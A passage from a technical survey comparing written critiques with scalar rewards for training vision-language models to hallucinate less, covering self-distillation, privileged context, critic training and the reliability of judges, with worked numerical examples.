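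This is closely related to training on a reward. Luo and colleagues show that, for a favourable critique $c^+$, the same policy maximizes the expected value of $\log p(c^+ \mid x, y)$ minus a KL penalty. That is the objective $J$ from the section on PPO, with $\beta = 1$ and the log-probability of a favourable critique as the scalar reward. In the ideal case, then, only the critic's probability of approving a caption matters, not whether an unfavourable critique would have been about the colour or an invented spoon.

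The details of unfavourable critiques can still help a real model because it has limited data and must generalize from one critique to another. Luo and colleagues argue that a model's knowledge of language lets it combine mixed comments. For example, if one response is described as correct but wordy and another as brief but wrong, the model may be able to use both critiques to write a response that is correct and brief.

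They tested the method on mathematics by training Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. In the first, the model learned from GPT-5-nano's critiques of one right and one wrong answer to each problem. In the second, the model wrote new answers with a favourable critique in its prompt, and GPT-5-nano critiqued those answers. If the prompt said "correct and clear" but the answer was wrong, the model learned to associate that answer with the new, unfavourable critique.

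The first stage raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%, below the 30.4% from fine-tuning on correct answers alone. The second stage raised it to 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%. GPT-5-nano produced both the critiques and the scores for GRPO from the same prompt, so the two methods had the same critic. Despite the paper's title, the method still uses some scalars. Luo and colleagues used correctness labels to select the answers for the first stage, and GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which critiques counted as favourable.

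The model learned to respond to the critiques. On the MATH500 benchmark, it scored 68.5% with a favourable critique in its prompt and 17.1% with one that called the answer incoherent and incomplete, compared with 63.8% for the original model. In the second stage, critiques that praised brevity made answers shorter and shorter until Luo and colleagues filtered those critiques out. A captioning model could lose coverage in the same way if its critic praised concise captions.

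### Reading the same answer again

A feedback-conditional policy needs a favourable critique in its prompt whenever someone uses it. Self-distillation avoids this by training the model to make, without the feedback, the predictions it makes with the feedback in view. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization). It works as follows:

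1. The model answers a question in the ordinary way.
2. It receives feedback $f$ on the answer, such as an error message or a critique.
3. With $f$ added to the prompt, the same model recalculates the probabilities at each position in the answer it has already written. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. Training moves the predictions made without the feedback towards those made with it.

The model with the feedback is called the teacher and the model without it the student, although they start with the same weights. With an image $I$ added to the input, the loss is

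$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I, x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \text{stopgrad}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I, x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

The "stopgrad" operation keeps the teacher's predictions fixed during an update. Without it, training could also lower the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

Suppose the model wrote "A red pot full of berries on a table" and the feedback is "The pot is silver. The berries inside it are red." These are invented probabilities for the word after "A".

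| Next word | Without feedback | With feedback | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| silver | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

The KL divergence at this position is 0.60 × 2.48 − 0.30 × 1.10 + 0.10 × 0.69, or about 1.23. Reducing it makes "red" less likely and "silver" more likely. At "table", the feedback changes the predictions little, so the update is close to zero.

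Hübotter and colleagues show that the log ratio plays the role of GRPO's advantage. Unlike that advantage, it varies from word to word and also covers words the policy could have written but did not. SDPO can therefore raise the probability of "silver" after a rollout that said "red", whereas GRPO can reward "silver" only when some rollout contains it. SDPO can also learn from a group where every answer fails, if the feedback is useful.

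The extra computation takes little time, because calculating probabilities for existing text is much faster than generating new text. Instability is a bigger problem. When the teacher used the student's latest weights at every step, training eventually diverged, and the best accuracy on a coding benchmark was 36.1%. The student reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at its initial weights, and 49.3% and 50.6% with two kinds of slowly changing teacher.

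### Learning from revisions and predicting critiques

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use "self-distillation" for a different procedure. The model writes an answer $y_0$, receives a critique, and writes a revised answer $y_1$. Training then makes $y_1$ more or less likely as a first answer, in proportion to

$$A = R(y_1) - \text{mean}\big[R(y_0)\big]$$

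where $R$ is an ordinary scalar reward and the mean covers a group of first answers. As in Re3Cap, the text helps the model find a better answer and the reward determines whether to learn from it. Song and colleagues found, however, that training was more stable without a correction like Re3Cap's for having sampled the revision with extra text in the input.

Comparing revisions with first answers matters when critiques work well. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a quarter of the first answers are right but all the revisions are. Each revision then has an advantage of +0.75 over the average first answer. If the revisions were compared only with one another, their advantages would all be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

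Song and colleagues' other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique by adding $-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_0)$ to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. Volcano's training loss contains the same term. The method is meant to improve the model's internal representation of the task by using critiques, which are available for every answer, even when success is too rare for the reward to give much information.

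Training a model to write critiques probably works only alongside other training. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a model solely to reproduce brief critiques written by GPT-5-nano, its average accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%.

### Comparisons with GRPO on text tasks

Most direct comparisons of these methods with GRPO use code, puzzles and mathematics. The table gives accuracy after training, without feedback on the test answers.

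| Study | Task and model | GRPO | Methods that use written feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Five maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.4% | Feedback-conditional policy: 38.7% |
| Hübotter and colleagues | LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | SDPO: 48.8% |
| Song and colleagues | Knights and Knaves puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3% | Learning from revisions: 80.2%; feedback modelling: 88.0% |
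| Song and colleagues | MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.6% | Learning from revisions: 54.8%; feedback modelling: 56.7% |

SDPO's feedback on code consisted of error messages and failed tests. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the teacher's input could also include that solution. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with the error feedback alone, 42.6% with a successful solution alone, and 48.3% with both. The error feedback was therefore useful, but a successful solution helped at least as much.

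SDPO can outperform GRPO even without written feedback. On science questions and tool use, Hübotter and colleagues gave the teacher only successful answers from the same group, and SDPO reached an overall accuracy of 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Its answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of the information in the feedback from the effect of assigning it to particular tokens. They averaged SDPO's token advantages into one number per answer, which is as coarse as GRPO's signal. This version still beat GRPO, and the token-level versions did even better. Part of the benefit of rich feedback therefore remained with a single scalar per answer.

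SDPO depends on a model's ability to use feedback in its prompt, and smaller models are worse at this. It outperformed GRPO by a large margin with Qwen3-8B and slightly with Qwen3-0.6B, but did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. If a model can't work out which part of its answer an error message refers to, the teacher's probabilities give the student poor guidance. Hübotter and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the SDPO and GRPO advantages, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's. This helped Qwen3-0.6B considerably but was slightly worse than SDPO alone on Qwen3-8B.

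Song and colleagues got much larger gains on puzzles than in mathematics. Their critic had 235 billion parameters and the model it was teaching had 8 billion, so some of the improvement may reflect knowledge passed down from a stronger model. A scalar reward from the same critic could have carried much less of that knowledge.

Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with only a statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Learning from revisions then worked much less well on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Since the training procedure was the same, this is good evidence that the content of the critiques helped. But including critiques in training wasn't enough to improve the model's first answers. When the researchers used ordinary GRPO over two turns, with the critique in the second prompt, first-turn accuracy on Knights and Knaves was 35.2%, slightly below single-turn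 GRPO.

In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods and found smaller and less consistent benefits. They trained with each method on 4,000 mathematics problems, using GPT-4o as the critic, and averaged the results over eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 50.3% |
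| GRPO | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| SDPO | 38.8% | 61.5% |
| Feedback modelling | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, both SDPO and feedback modelling did slightly worse than GRPO. Li and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, which they may have tuned more carefully. Their critic also described mistakes in mathematical reasoning, which are harder to locate than a program's runtime error. Still, the results suggest that the large gains in the original papers depend on the task and the feedback.

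MulFeRL combines critiques with rewards. It uses a critique only when all eight answers to a problem fail, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal. The model then tries again with the critique, up to twice. If only some of the new answers are right, GRPO trains on the mixed group. If all of them are right, a loss similar to DPO's favours the new answers over the earlier failures. Without these extra attempts, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 78.7% to 70.8%, the same as with GRPO.

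### Limiting the teacher to what the image shows

Researchers call information that only the teacher receives privileged context. For a vision-language model, it could be the correct answer, a critique, a caption or a closer view of the image. Privileged context can teach the student to hallucinate. Suppose a caption writer knew that the berries in a photograph were cranberries, but nobody could tell this from the photograph. If the teacher receives that caption, the student learns to write "cranberries" without visual evidence. The word is correct for this photograph, but the same habit will produce false details about other images.

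Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViCuR*, express this gap as the conditional mutual information

$$I(Y_t;\, R \mid X,\, Y_{<t})$$

which measures how much the privileged context $R$ tells the teacher about the next token $Y_t$ beyond what the image and question $X$ and the earlier tokens already determine. For a reference answer, this is generally above zero. If $R$ is a description that could in principle be worked out from $X$, it is zero. Real descriptions only approximate this, because the person or model writing them may add something that is not visible.

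ViCuR therefore gives the teacher written visual cues, such as the relevant relations in a geometry diagram, instead of the answer. It also adds a small module that helps the student gather the corresponding evidence from the image. Tian and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, most of them in visual mathematics.

| Training | 2B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
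| None | 45.4% | 60.8% |
| Self-distillation, teacher has the answer | 44.9% | 58.2% |
| Self-distillation with ViCuR | 46.1% | 59.4% |
| Distillation from a larger teacher with ViCuR | 47.6% | 65.0% |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 65.4% |

Self-distillation from the answer made both models worse than before training. The students also began to write "Hint", the word that introduced the privileged context in the teacher's prompt, and used it more often as training went on. Visual cues reduced both problems, but GRPO still had the highest average at both sizes, even against distillation from a larger model. However, GRPO sampled five responses per question and the other methods sampled one, so the comparison doesn't control for the amount of sampling.

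In a separate test on geometry problems, without the extra module, replacing the answer with visual cues raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the 2B model and 4.4 points for the 8B model, so the choice of privileged context matters a good deal. "The pot is silver" is suitable feedback because the student can check it against the photograph, and Volcano's training critiques followed the same principle.

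### When the teacher follows the student's mistake

A teacher with suitable information can still give poor guidance, because it predicts each word from both the privileged context and the student's text so far, which may already contain a hallucination. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *OPD-Aha*, using a teacher that receives a high-resolution close-up of the relevant part of the image.

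They gave the teacher longer and longer portions of responses in which the student had reached a wrong answer. After a short portion, the teacher still assigned a higher probability to the correct answer, but near the middle of the response it began to assign a higher probability to the student's wrong answer. From then on, teacher and student made similar predictions, so the distillation loss provided little correction where the student needed it most.

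The image still had some influence, however. Qiu and colleagues ran the same teacher twice on the same text, once with the real image and once with a blank image of uniform colour. Compared with the blank image, the real one still shifted probability towards the correct answer. They use this difference to build a new target for the student. If $p^+$ is the teacher's prediction with the real image and $p^0$ its prediction with the blank one, the target for word $v$ is

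$$q(v) \propto p^+(v)\left(\frac{p^+(v)}{p^0(v)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose the student has written several sentences about a red pot and is about to name its colour again. In this invented example, $\beta = 1$ and only two words are possible.

| Word | Real image | Blank image | Ratio | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| silver | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.00 | 0.8 |

The teacher ordinarily gives "red" a higher probability because of the earlier text, but the new target favours "silver" because the image makes that word more likely. The image comparison in mDPO relies on a similar contrast.

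On six benchmarks of fine visual detail, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 70.1% before training, 72.7% after GRPO, 76.4% after standard distillation from the closer view, and 80.4% with the new target ($\beta = 4$). The 9B model's scores followed the same order. The trained students also interrupted their output more often with words such as "wait" and "actually", and the words that followed depended less on the earlier text and more on the image.

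Distillation beat GRPO here but lost to it in the ViCuR experiments. The tasks differ, and so does the privileged context. A magnified view supplies detail that the student may have missed, while a written cue mainly indicates where to look. Neither is a critique, and Qiu and colleagues did not test written feedback. A critique that explicitly calls the pot silver might keep the teacher accurate for longer than an image does, or a long description built around a red pot might outweigh the critique too.

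### Letting the reward set the direction

In SDPO, the teacher determines both which tokens should become more likely and by how much. If it misinterprets the feedback or repeats the student's mistake, it can make the wrong tokens more likely. *VISD* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk in a video question-answering model. The scalar reward determines whether a response becomes more or less likely, and the feedback affects only how strongly each token changes.

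A judge model examines the video, the student's response, the verified answer and the evidence for it. It then writes feedback on whether the answer is correct, whether the reasoning supports it, and whether the response refers to the right times and places. The teacher receives the answer, the evidence and this feedback. For each token, let $\Delta_t$ be the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, as in the last column of the SDPO example, and let $A$ be the response's ordinary advantage. The token's new advantage is

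$$\hat{A}_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda m_t\big], \qquad m_t = \text{clip}\big(e^{\,\text{sign}(A)\,\Delta_t},\; 1-\epsilon,\; 1+\epsilon\big)$$

Tokens that are likely under the teacher get a larger reward when the advantage is positive, and tokens that are unlikely under the teacher get a larger penalty when it is negative. The clip limits the adjustment. Training gradually reduces $\lambda$ to zero, leaving only the reward.

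The table shows the three methods applied to "A red pot full of berries on a table", using the earlier probabilities and an advantage of −1. For VISD, we assume that $\lambda = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.2$, and the feedback leaves the probability of "table" unchanged.

| Word | GRPO | SDPO | VISD |
|---|---|---|---|
| red (written) | −1 | −2.48 | −1.2 |
| silver (not written) | none | +1.10 | none |
| table (written) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

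VISD penalizes "red" more than "table", but it still penalizes "table", and it does not directly raise the probability of "silver". It gives up some of the feedback's precision in exchange for protection against a bad teacher. Like GRPO, it learns nothing from a group with identical rewards.

Lin and colleagues also trained a version whose teacher received the verified answer information but no feedback from the judge. On V-STAR, a benchmark that asks what happens in a video, when and where, this version answered 59.7% of the questions correctly, and the full method answered 61.9%. Their average scores on a broader set of video benchmarks were 46.8 and 48.0. Open-o3-Video, a model trained with scalar rewards from the same kind of starting point, scored 60.1% on V-STAR and 44.9 on the broader set. The judge's comments therefore seem to improve performance beyond what the answer information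 provides, but the gain is small, and none of these tests measures how often the model describes things that are not there.

SARGO, a method from November 2026, also applies token weights to a scalar advantage, but its privileged context consists of object labels and captions. For the berry photograph, this context might list a pot, berries and a table and include the caption "A silver pot full of red berries". Because this text describes only the image, it is the same whether the model wrote "red pot" or "silver pot". A critique would identify "red" as wrong. In SARGO, any signal about the error has to come from how the description changes the probability of each word in the response.

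LLaVA-RLHF's reward model used captions to produce one score per response, whereas SARGO uses text about the image to distribute the advantage among the tokens. If SARGO reduces hallucination more than GRPO does, that would support using such text for credit assignment, but it would not show that critiques work better than scalar rewards.

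## Where critiques come from and what happens when they are wrong

Every method so far relies on a person, a model or a program to tell hallucinations from accurate statements. If that judgement is wrong, the policy can learn a mistake from either a critique or a scalar reward. A critique can be wrong in more ways, because it has to locate the error, describe it and often supply the correct detail.

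### People, text-only models and models that see the image

*Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (2017) trained a captioning model on people's written feedback, arguing that descriptive feedback would help with credit assignment. People are still accurate critics, but they are slow. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 annotators score, rank and explain responses to 30,000 prompts, which took two months. The 9,575 image questions that called for a long answer took over eight minutes each, or about 1,300 hours in total.

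A text-only model is cheaper if the images are already annotated. GPT-3.5 wrote Volcano's training critiques from captions and object lists, and GPT-4 did the same for DRESS. Human ratings of GPT-4's feedback averaged 0.91 for critiques and 0.96 for suggested refinements. Such a critic misses errors that the annotations don't cover, and it may reject true details that the annotators left out.

A stronger vision model, such as the GPT-4V that Xiao and colleagues used for HSA-DPO, can check details that nobody annotated, but it can also misperceive them. Using the model as its own critic is cheapest, but it is likely to miss its own errors.

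In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) measured how much the source of a critique matters. They collected 1,645 answers to questions about images, each with a short chain of reasoning. Three trained annotators marked the faulty steps and explained what was wrong. Vision-language models then revised the answers twice, once with the human critiques and once with their own. The correction gain is the percentage of wrong answers a model fixed minus the percentage of right answers it made wrong.

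| Model | Quality of its critiques (people: 86.5) | Gain with human critiques | Gain with its own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.3 | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| InternVL2 76B | 26.4 | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 37.4 | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 21.8 | 40.3 | −8.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 7.5 | 2.3 | −17.9 |

The quality score combines how well a model judges the final answer, how well it judges each step, and whether its explanations are right. A negative gain means the critiques did more harm than good. These are 2024 models, and current ones are probably better critics. Part of the gain from human critiques comes from the verdicts alone. A correct verdict shows which answers to leave unchanged, and on a yes/no question, a verdict that "yes" is wrong also reveals the right answer.

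Wu and colleagues also found that adding step-by-step verdicts and explanations to human critiques consistently improved the revisions. Adding the same detail to model-written critiques brought no consistent improvement and sometimes made the revisions worse. This qualifies the Volcano argument that language works better because it carries more information, since the extra information has to be correct to help.

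The models had more trouble judging perception than reasoning, while people were slightly better at perception. The models also tended to approve whatever they read. LLaVA-v1.6 34B marked only 5.7% of its inputs as incorrect. A method called LookBack reduced both problems by turning each step into small questions, such as "Is the toilet directly behind the cat?", and answering them from the image before writing the critique. It raised InternVL2 26B's critique score on perception tasks from 15.0 to 37.2, and its self-correction gain from 6.0 to 14.4.

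### Training critics with numbers

Researchers often train critics with the scores and preference labels that critiques are supposed to improve on. For Critic-V, whose critic comments on another model's answers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o plant one to five false details in correct answers. Three vision-language models then criticized the altered answers. If $G$ is the set of planted errors and $C$ the set of errors that a critique names, the critique's score is

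$$\frac{|G \cap C|}{|G \cup C|} + \alpha \cdot (\text{a quality score from GPT-4o})$$

Suppose the planted errors are a red pot and a spoon. A critique that names only the pot gets 1/2 for the first term. One that names both errors but also objects to the table gets 2/3, and one that objects to ten things, including both errors, gets 2/10. The first term discourages the critic from objecting to everything. These scores rank the critiques, and DPO trains the critic to prefer the higher-ranked ones.

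*ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to find planted errors. GPT-4 changes one short phrase in a human-written caption of about 200 words, for example from "silver pot" to "red pot". The model sees the image and the altered caption and must return the false phrase, without having to correct it. It receives a reward of 0.9 for matching the planted error and 0.1 for following the output format, so training needs no judge model.

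After this training, the models also hallucinated less in their own captions. On 500 COCO images, CHAIR per response fell from 28.0% to 25.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 26.4% to 21.0% for the 72B version. The 7B difference is only 14 captions, and CHAIR doesn't measure whether the captions became less complete. Still, the 72B result suggests that a scalar reward can reduce hallucination when it applies to a short answer that identifies one error. Scoring a short answer avoids much of the credit-assignment problem of giving one score to a long caption.

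The same training made the models worse at finding some kinds of error. On ViCrit-Bench, a test with 607 planted errors, the 7B model's overall accuracy rose from 21.9% to 35.6%, and its accuracy on colour errors rose from 23.8% to 46.3%. But its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 21.5% on errors in quoted text and from 9.9% to 6.2% on spatial errors. Wang and colleagues blame an imbalance in the training data. The task was also hard for the strongest models of the time, with OpenAI's o3 finding 47.7% of the errors.

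Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compare learning from written explanations with learning from labels more directly in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*. They started with 40,000 pairs of responses, each with a preference label and an explanation by GPT. They discarded the explanations and used GRPO to reward Qwen2.5-VL-7B for choosing the preferred response after writing its own reasoning. They also trained a version to imitate the explanations and verdicts for the same pairs.

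| Training | Correct choices, VLRewardBench | Correct choices, MM-RLHF benchmark | HallusionBench | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 71.8% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| Imitating explanations and verdicts | 51.9% | 72.1% | 66.9% | 3.79 |
| GRPO, reward for format only | 55.6% | 69.6% | 66.9% | 3.72 |
| GRPO, reward for matching the label | 61.5% | 74.7% | 71.3% | 3.86 |

The first two columns measure how well the model judges, and the last two measure hallucination in its own answers. Training on the labels alone worked best on all four tests, although the gain on MMHal-Bench is too small to mean much. The comparison changes the training method as well as the signal, so it may be that the explanations were useful but imitation was a poor way to learn from them.

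Training a model to answer better can make it worse at judging answers. When researchers trained the same base model on reasoning questions instead, its average accuracy on the two judging benchmarks fell from 61.3% to 57.2%. Training it on the preference labels afterwards raised its judging accuracy to 64.9% and slightly improved its answers too. The initial drop points to a risk for systems like Volcano, which use one model both to write answers and to critique them.

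### Writing a critique before giving a score

An ordinary reward model outputs a number without giving reasons. *MM-RLHF* introduces one that first writes a critique $c$ and then uses it to score the response. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, with critiques $c_w$ and $c_l$, training lowers

$$-\log \pi(c_w \mid I,x,y_w) - \log \pi(c_l \mid I,x,y_l) - \log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w,c_w) - r(I,x,y_l,c_l)\big)$$

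The first two terms teach the model to write the critiques, and the last is the usual reward-model loss with the critiques added to the input. GPT-4o wrote the training critiques by expanding the human annotators' reasons, which were too brief to be good training targets.

Critiques made the model's scores more accurate. Without them, it ranked every pair of responses correctly for about 50% of prompts. Training on the annotators' brief reasons improved this figure by 5%, and training on the expanded reasons by 17%. When the researchers supplied human critiques at test time, it reached about 90%. The test set has only 170 pairs, and a human critique may largely reveal the human ranking. Even so, the last result suggests that the hard part is writing an accurate critique, since the model scored responses well when given one.

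The scoring part is trained only on reference critiques, so its training doesn't include the model's own mistaken ones. Averaging the scores from several sampled critiques didn't help much, as one would expect if the critiques repeat the same mistakes.

Evidence from text models is similar. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, found that high-quality critiques from language models made reward models more accurate and reduced the amount of preference data they needed. Critic-RM, another text reward model, also writes a critique and a score, but *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Critic-RM's critiques as mainly a by-product of the score, not advice a model could use to revise its answer.

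The policy in *MM-RLHF* doesn't receive the critiques either. It learns from preference pairs by DPO, with a larger $\beta$ for pairs that differ more in reward. After this training, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but its hallucination rate on that benchmark stayed at 38.5%. CHAIR per response fell from 44.0% to 41.7%. A more accurate reward model therefore doesn't guarantee a large drop in hallucination.

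### Endorsing the error

A critic usually sees the answer and the image together. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* that a false claim in the answer can influence how the critic interprets the image, so that it endorses the claim instead of flagging it.

They connect this to the way models complete familiar scenes. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B described a photograph of a wakeboarder by saying that the tow rope was attached to a boat, although no boat was visible. When they asked the same model for a list of separate facts, it wrote that the rope led to an unseen source. Their method, TIGER, therefore keeps the two readings apart:

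1. The model lists facts from the image alone, such as (pot, is, silver).
2. It lists the claims in the answer without the image, such as (pot, is, red).
3. A program compares the lists and gives each claim a risk score, which rises when the image facts contradict the claim or fail to support it.
4. The model revises the riskiest claims.

To test the diagnosis, Zhao and colleagues chose 1,000 COCO images that contain a familiar cue, such as water, but lack an object that often goes with it, such as a boat. They counted how often the feedback mentioned the absent object. Ordinary critiques mentioned it for 5% of the images, written feedback based on the separate lists for 4%, and TIGER's feedback for 2%.

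This is weak evidence of endorsement. The count includes any mention, so a critique that correctly says "there is no boat" counts against the critic. TIGER's feedback also covers only the riskiest fifth of the claims, so it has fewer chances to mention anything. The difference between 5% and 4% could easily be due to chance.

Their other test measured the captions after revision.

| Feedback | CHAIR per response on COCO |
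|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Critique from the image and answer together | 8.0% |
| Written feedback from separate lists | about 7% |
| Separate lists with risk scores (TIGER) | 5.0% |

Ordinary critiques made the captions slightly worse, which is the amplification in the paper's title. But the increase is one point, about as large as the variation between runs. Separating the lists only returned the rate to its starting level, and the improvement came from ranking the claims by risk. The model was frozen and had no training as a critic, so the result may not carry over to a trained critic. Volcano's results fit the diagnosis, since its revisions contained more hallucinations than its first answers when it could not reject the revisions.

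Reward models can also endorse hallucinations, as written critiques can. A reward model also has to interpret the image to judge the answer, and Sun and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations. A program that checks the objects in an answer against human labels, as in the CHAIR reward, avoids this problem because it doesn't interpret the image.

### Acting on correct feedback

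An accurate critique helps only if the model follows it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this step in a text-only test. Models had to write passages that met strict requirements, such as an exact word count or a particular word in a particular position. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, so the feedback was always correct and complete. Each model could revise up to eight times.

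Average success rates ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The quality of the first drafts doesn't explain the gap, because when models revised the same drafts, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher than those of three models of similar size. Failing models often returned to a draft they had already written.

In another text-only study, *Feedback Friction* (2025), models kept giving wrong answers even after critiques from a model with access to the correct ones. The study found that the models' confidence, their familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning did not explain why the errors persisted. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly.

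*VISCO* is the only test here that involves images. With human critiques, the best models had correction gains of 74 to 78 points, so they followed most but not all of the feedback. LLaVA-OneVision 72B gained only 33 points and DeepSeek-VL 7B about 2. Difficulty following feedback was therefore a serious limitation for many of the open models used in hallucination research, but the text results suggest that it may be a minor one for the strongest current models. A correction such as changing "red" to "silver" is also easier than hitting an exact word count.

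### How often scores are wrong

Scores can be just as unreliable. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) points out that the standard benchmarks for visual judges require a model to choose the better of two responses. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time. Even after training on preference labels, LLaVA-Critic-R1 failed to match the label for 38.5% of the pairs on VLRewardBench and 25.3% on the MM-RLHF benchmark.

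The same weakness appears when a critic chooses among many responses. When Wang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question in MMStar, a general visual benchmark, at least one was right for 93.6% of the questions, but LLaVA-Critic-R1 selected a right answer for only 69.7%. An unreliable judge can still be useful, since this was better than a single answer (65.1%) or a majority vote (67.4%).

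Judges are more accurate on narrower questions. RLAIF-V's labels were far more accurate when the labeler checked one claim at a time than when it gave an overall rating. LookBack improved written critiques in much the same way, so how a judge checks the image may matter more than whether it writes a critique or gives a score.

For a given critic, though, the verdict is always at least as reliable as the explanation. In *VISCO*, an explanation counts as correct only if the critic has also correctly marked the step as wrong. A critic may notice that "red" is the wrong colour for a pot but incorrectly claim that the pot is gold. A method that keeps only the verdict discards the colour the critic proposes, whether it is right or wrong.

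### Wrong critiques and wrong scores in training

How much damage an error does depends on how training uses the feedback. Suppose an accurate caption should earn a reward of 1 and an inaccurate one 0, but the judge reverses the reward at random with probability $e$. The average rewards are then $1-e$ and $e$, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e$$

With an error rate of 25%, accurate captions still earn 0.5 more on average than inaccurate ones, so the errors slow learning but don't reverse it. More samples can compensate for random errors like these, but not for consistent ones. If the judge never detects wrong colours, "a red pot" always gets the same reward as "a silver pot".

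In SDPO, the false critique "The pot is gold" raises the probability of "gold" even if the policy has never sampled that word, which a wrong score cannot do. But the critique leaves the probability of an unrelated word like "table" roughly unchanged, while a wrong score of 0 in GRPO can penalize every word of an accurate caption.

With a feedback-conditional policy, the two kinds of error have much the same effect. In the earlier example, a critic that approved 90% of silver-pot captions and 10% of red-pot ones raised "silver" from 40% to 86%. If it wrongly approves 40% of the red-pot captions, the figure is

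$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = 60\%$$

This is still better than the original model, but much of the benefit is gone. A scalar judge that approved the same captions would reduce the benefit just as much.

Volcano limits the damage from false critiques by training every revision towards the dataset's reference answer. The model still learns to write false critiques, but it also learns to ignore them when it revises.

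The training experiments show that bad judgements sometimes harm the trained model. RLAIF-V's overall ratings led to far more hallucination than its more accurate claim-by-claim labels. Alqahtani and colleagues, however, found no consistent gain from repairing or removing HSA-DPO pairs that their judges had rejected. Either a modest number of bad rewrites does little harm, or the judges rejected the wrong pairs. Both studies trained with DPO, so neither tested a policy that takes critiques as input.

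Methods that combine the two signals can use one to check the other. In Re3Cap and in Song and colleagues' method for learning from revisions, a critique that leads to a worse answer tends to result in a low reward, so the policy learns to avoid that answer. This works only if the reward is accurate when the critique is wrong. If the same model writes the critique and gives the score, it will probably miss the same hallucinations in both.

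## Experiments that compare the two signals on the same base model

Researchers could test whether written critiques train a model better than scores by having one critic judge a set of responses. One copy of the model would receive the judgements as text and another would receive them as scores, with everything else kept the same. None of the four image experiments below meets all of these conditions. Each compares its signals on the same base model, but they differ in how much else they hold fixed.

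### Volcano's critiques and LLaVA-RLHF's reward

The claim about Volcano depends on a single comparison. Lee and colleagues built their main model on LLaVA-1.5, which is stronger than LLaVA-SFT+, the base model for LLaVA-RLHF. For a fairer test, they also fine-tuned LLaVA-SFT+ 7B on Volcano's critiques and revisions and called the result Volcano⁻. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published rates.

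| Model | MMHal-Bench score | Hallucination rate | Answers out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B (base) | 1.76 | 67% | 64 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B (scalar reward) | 2.05 | 68% | 65 |
| Volcano⁻ 7B (critiques) | 2.19 | 59% | 57 |

The gap between the two trained models is eight answers, or 8.3 percentage points. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of that gap is

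$$\sqrt{\frac{0.677 \times 0.323}{96} + \frac{0.594 \times 0.406}{96}} = 0.069$$

The 95% interval is 8.3 ± 1.96 × 6.9, or about −5 to 22 points. It includes zero, so the benchmark is too small to establish that Volcano⁻ hallucinates less.

Both models answered the same questions, so a paired test, which counts only the questions on which exactly one model hallucinated, could be more sensitive. With a gap of eight, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level in an exact paired test only if there were 12 or fewer such questions (12 would split ten to two). The models would have to agree on at least 84 of the 96 questions, and the published totals don't show whether they did.

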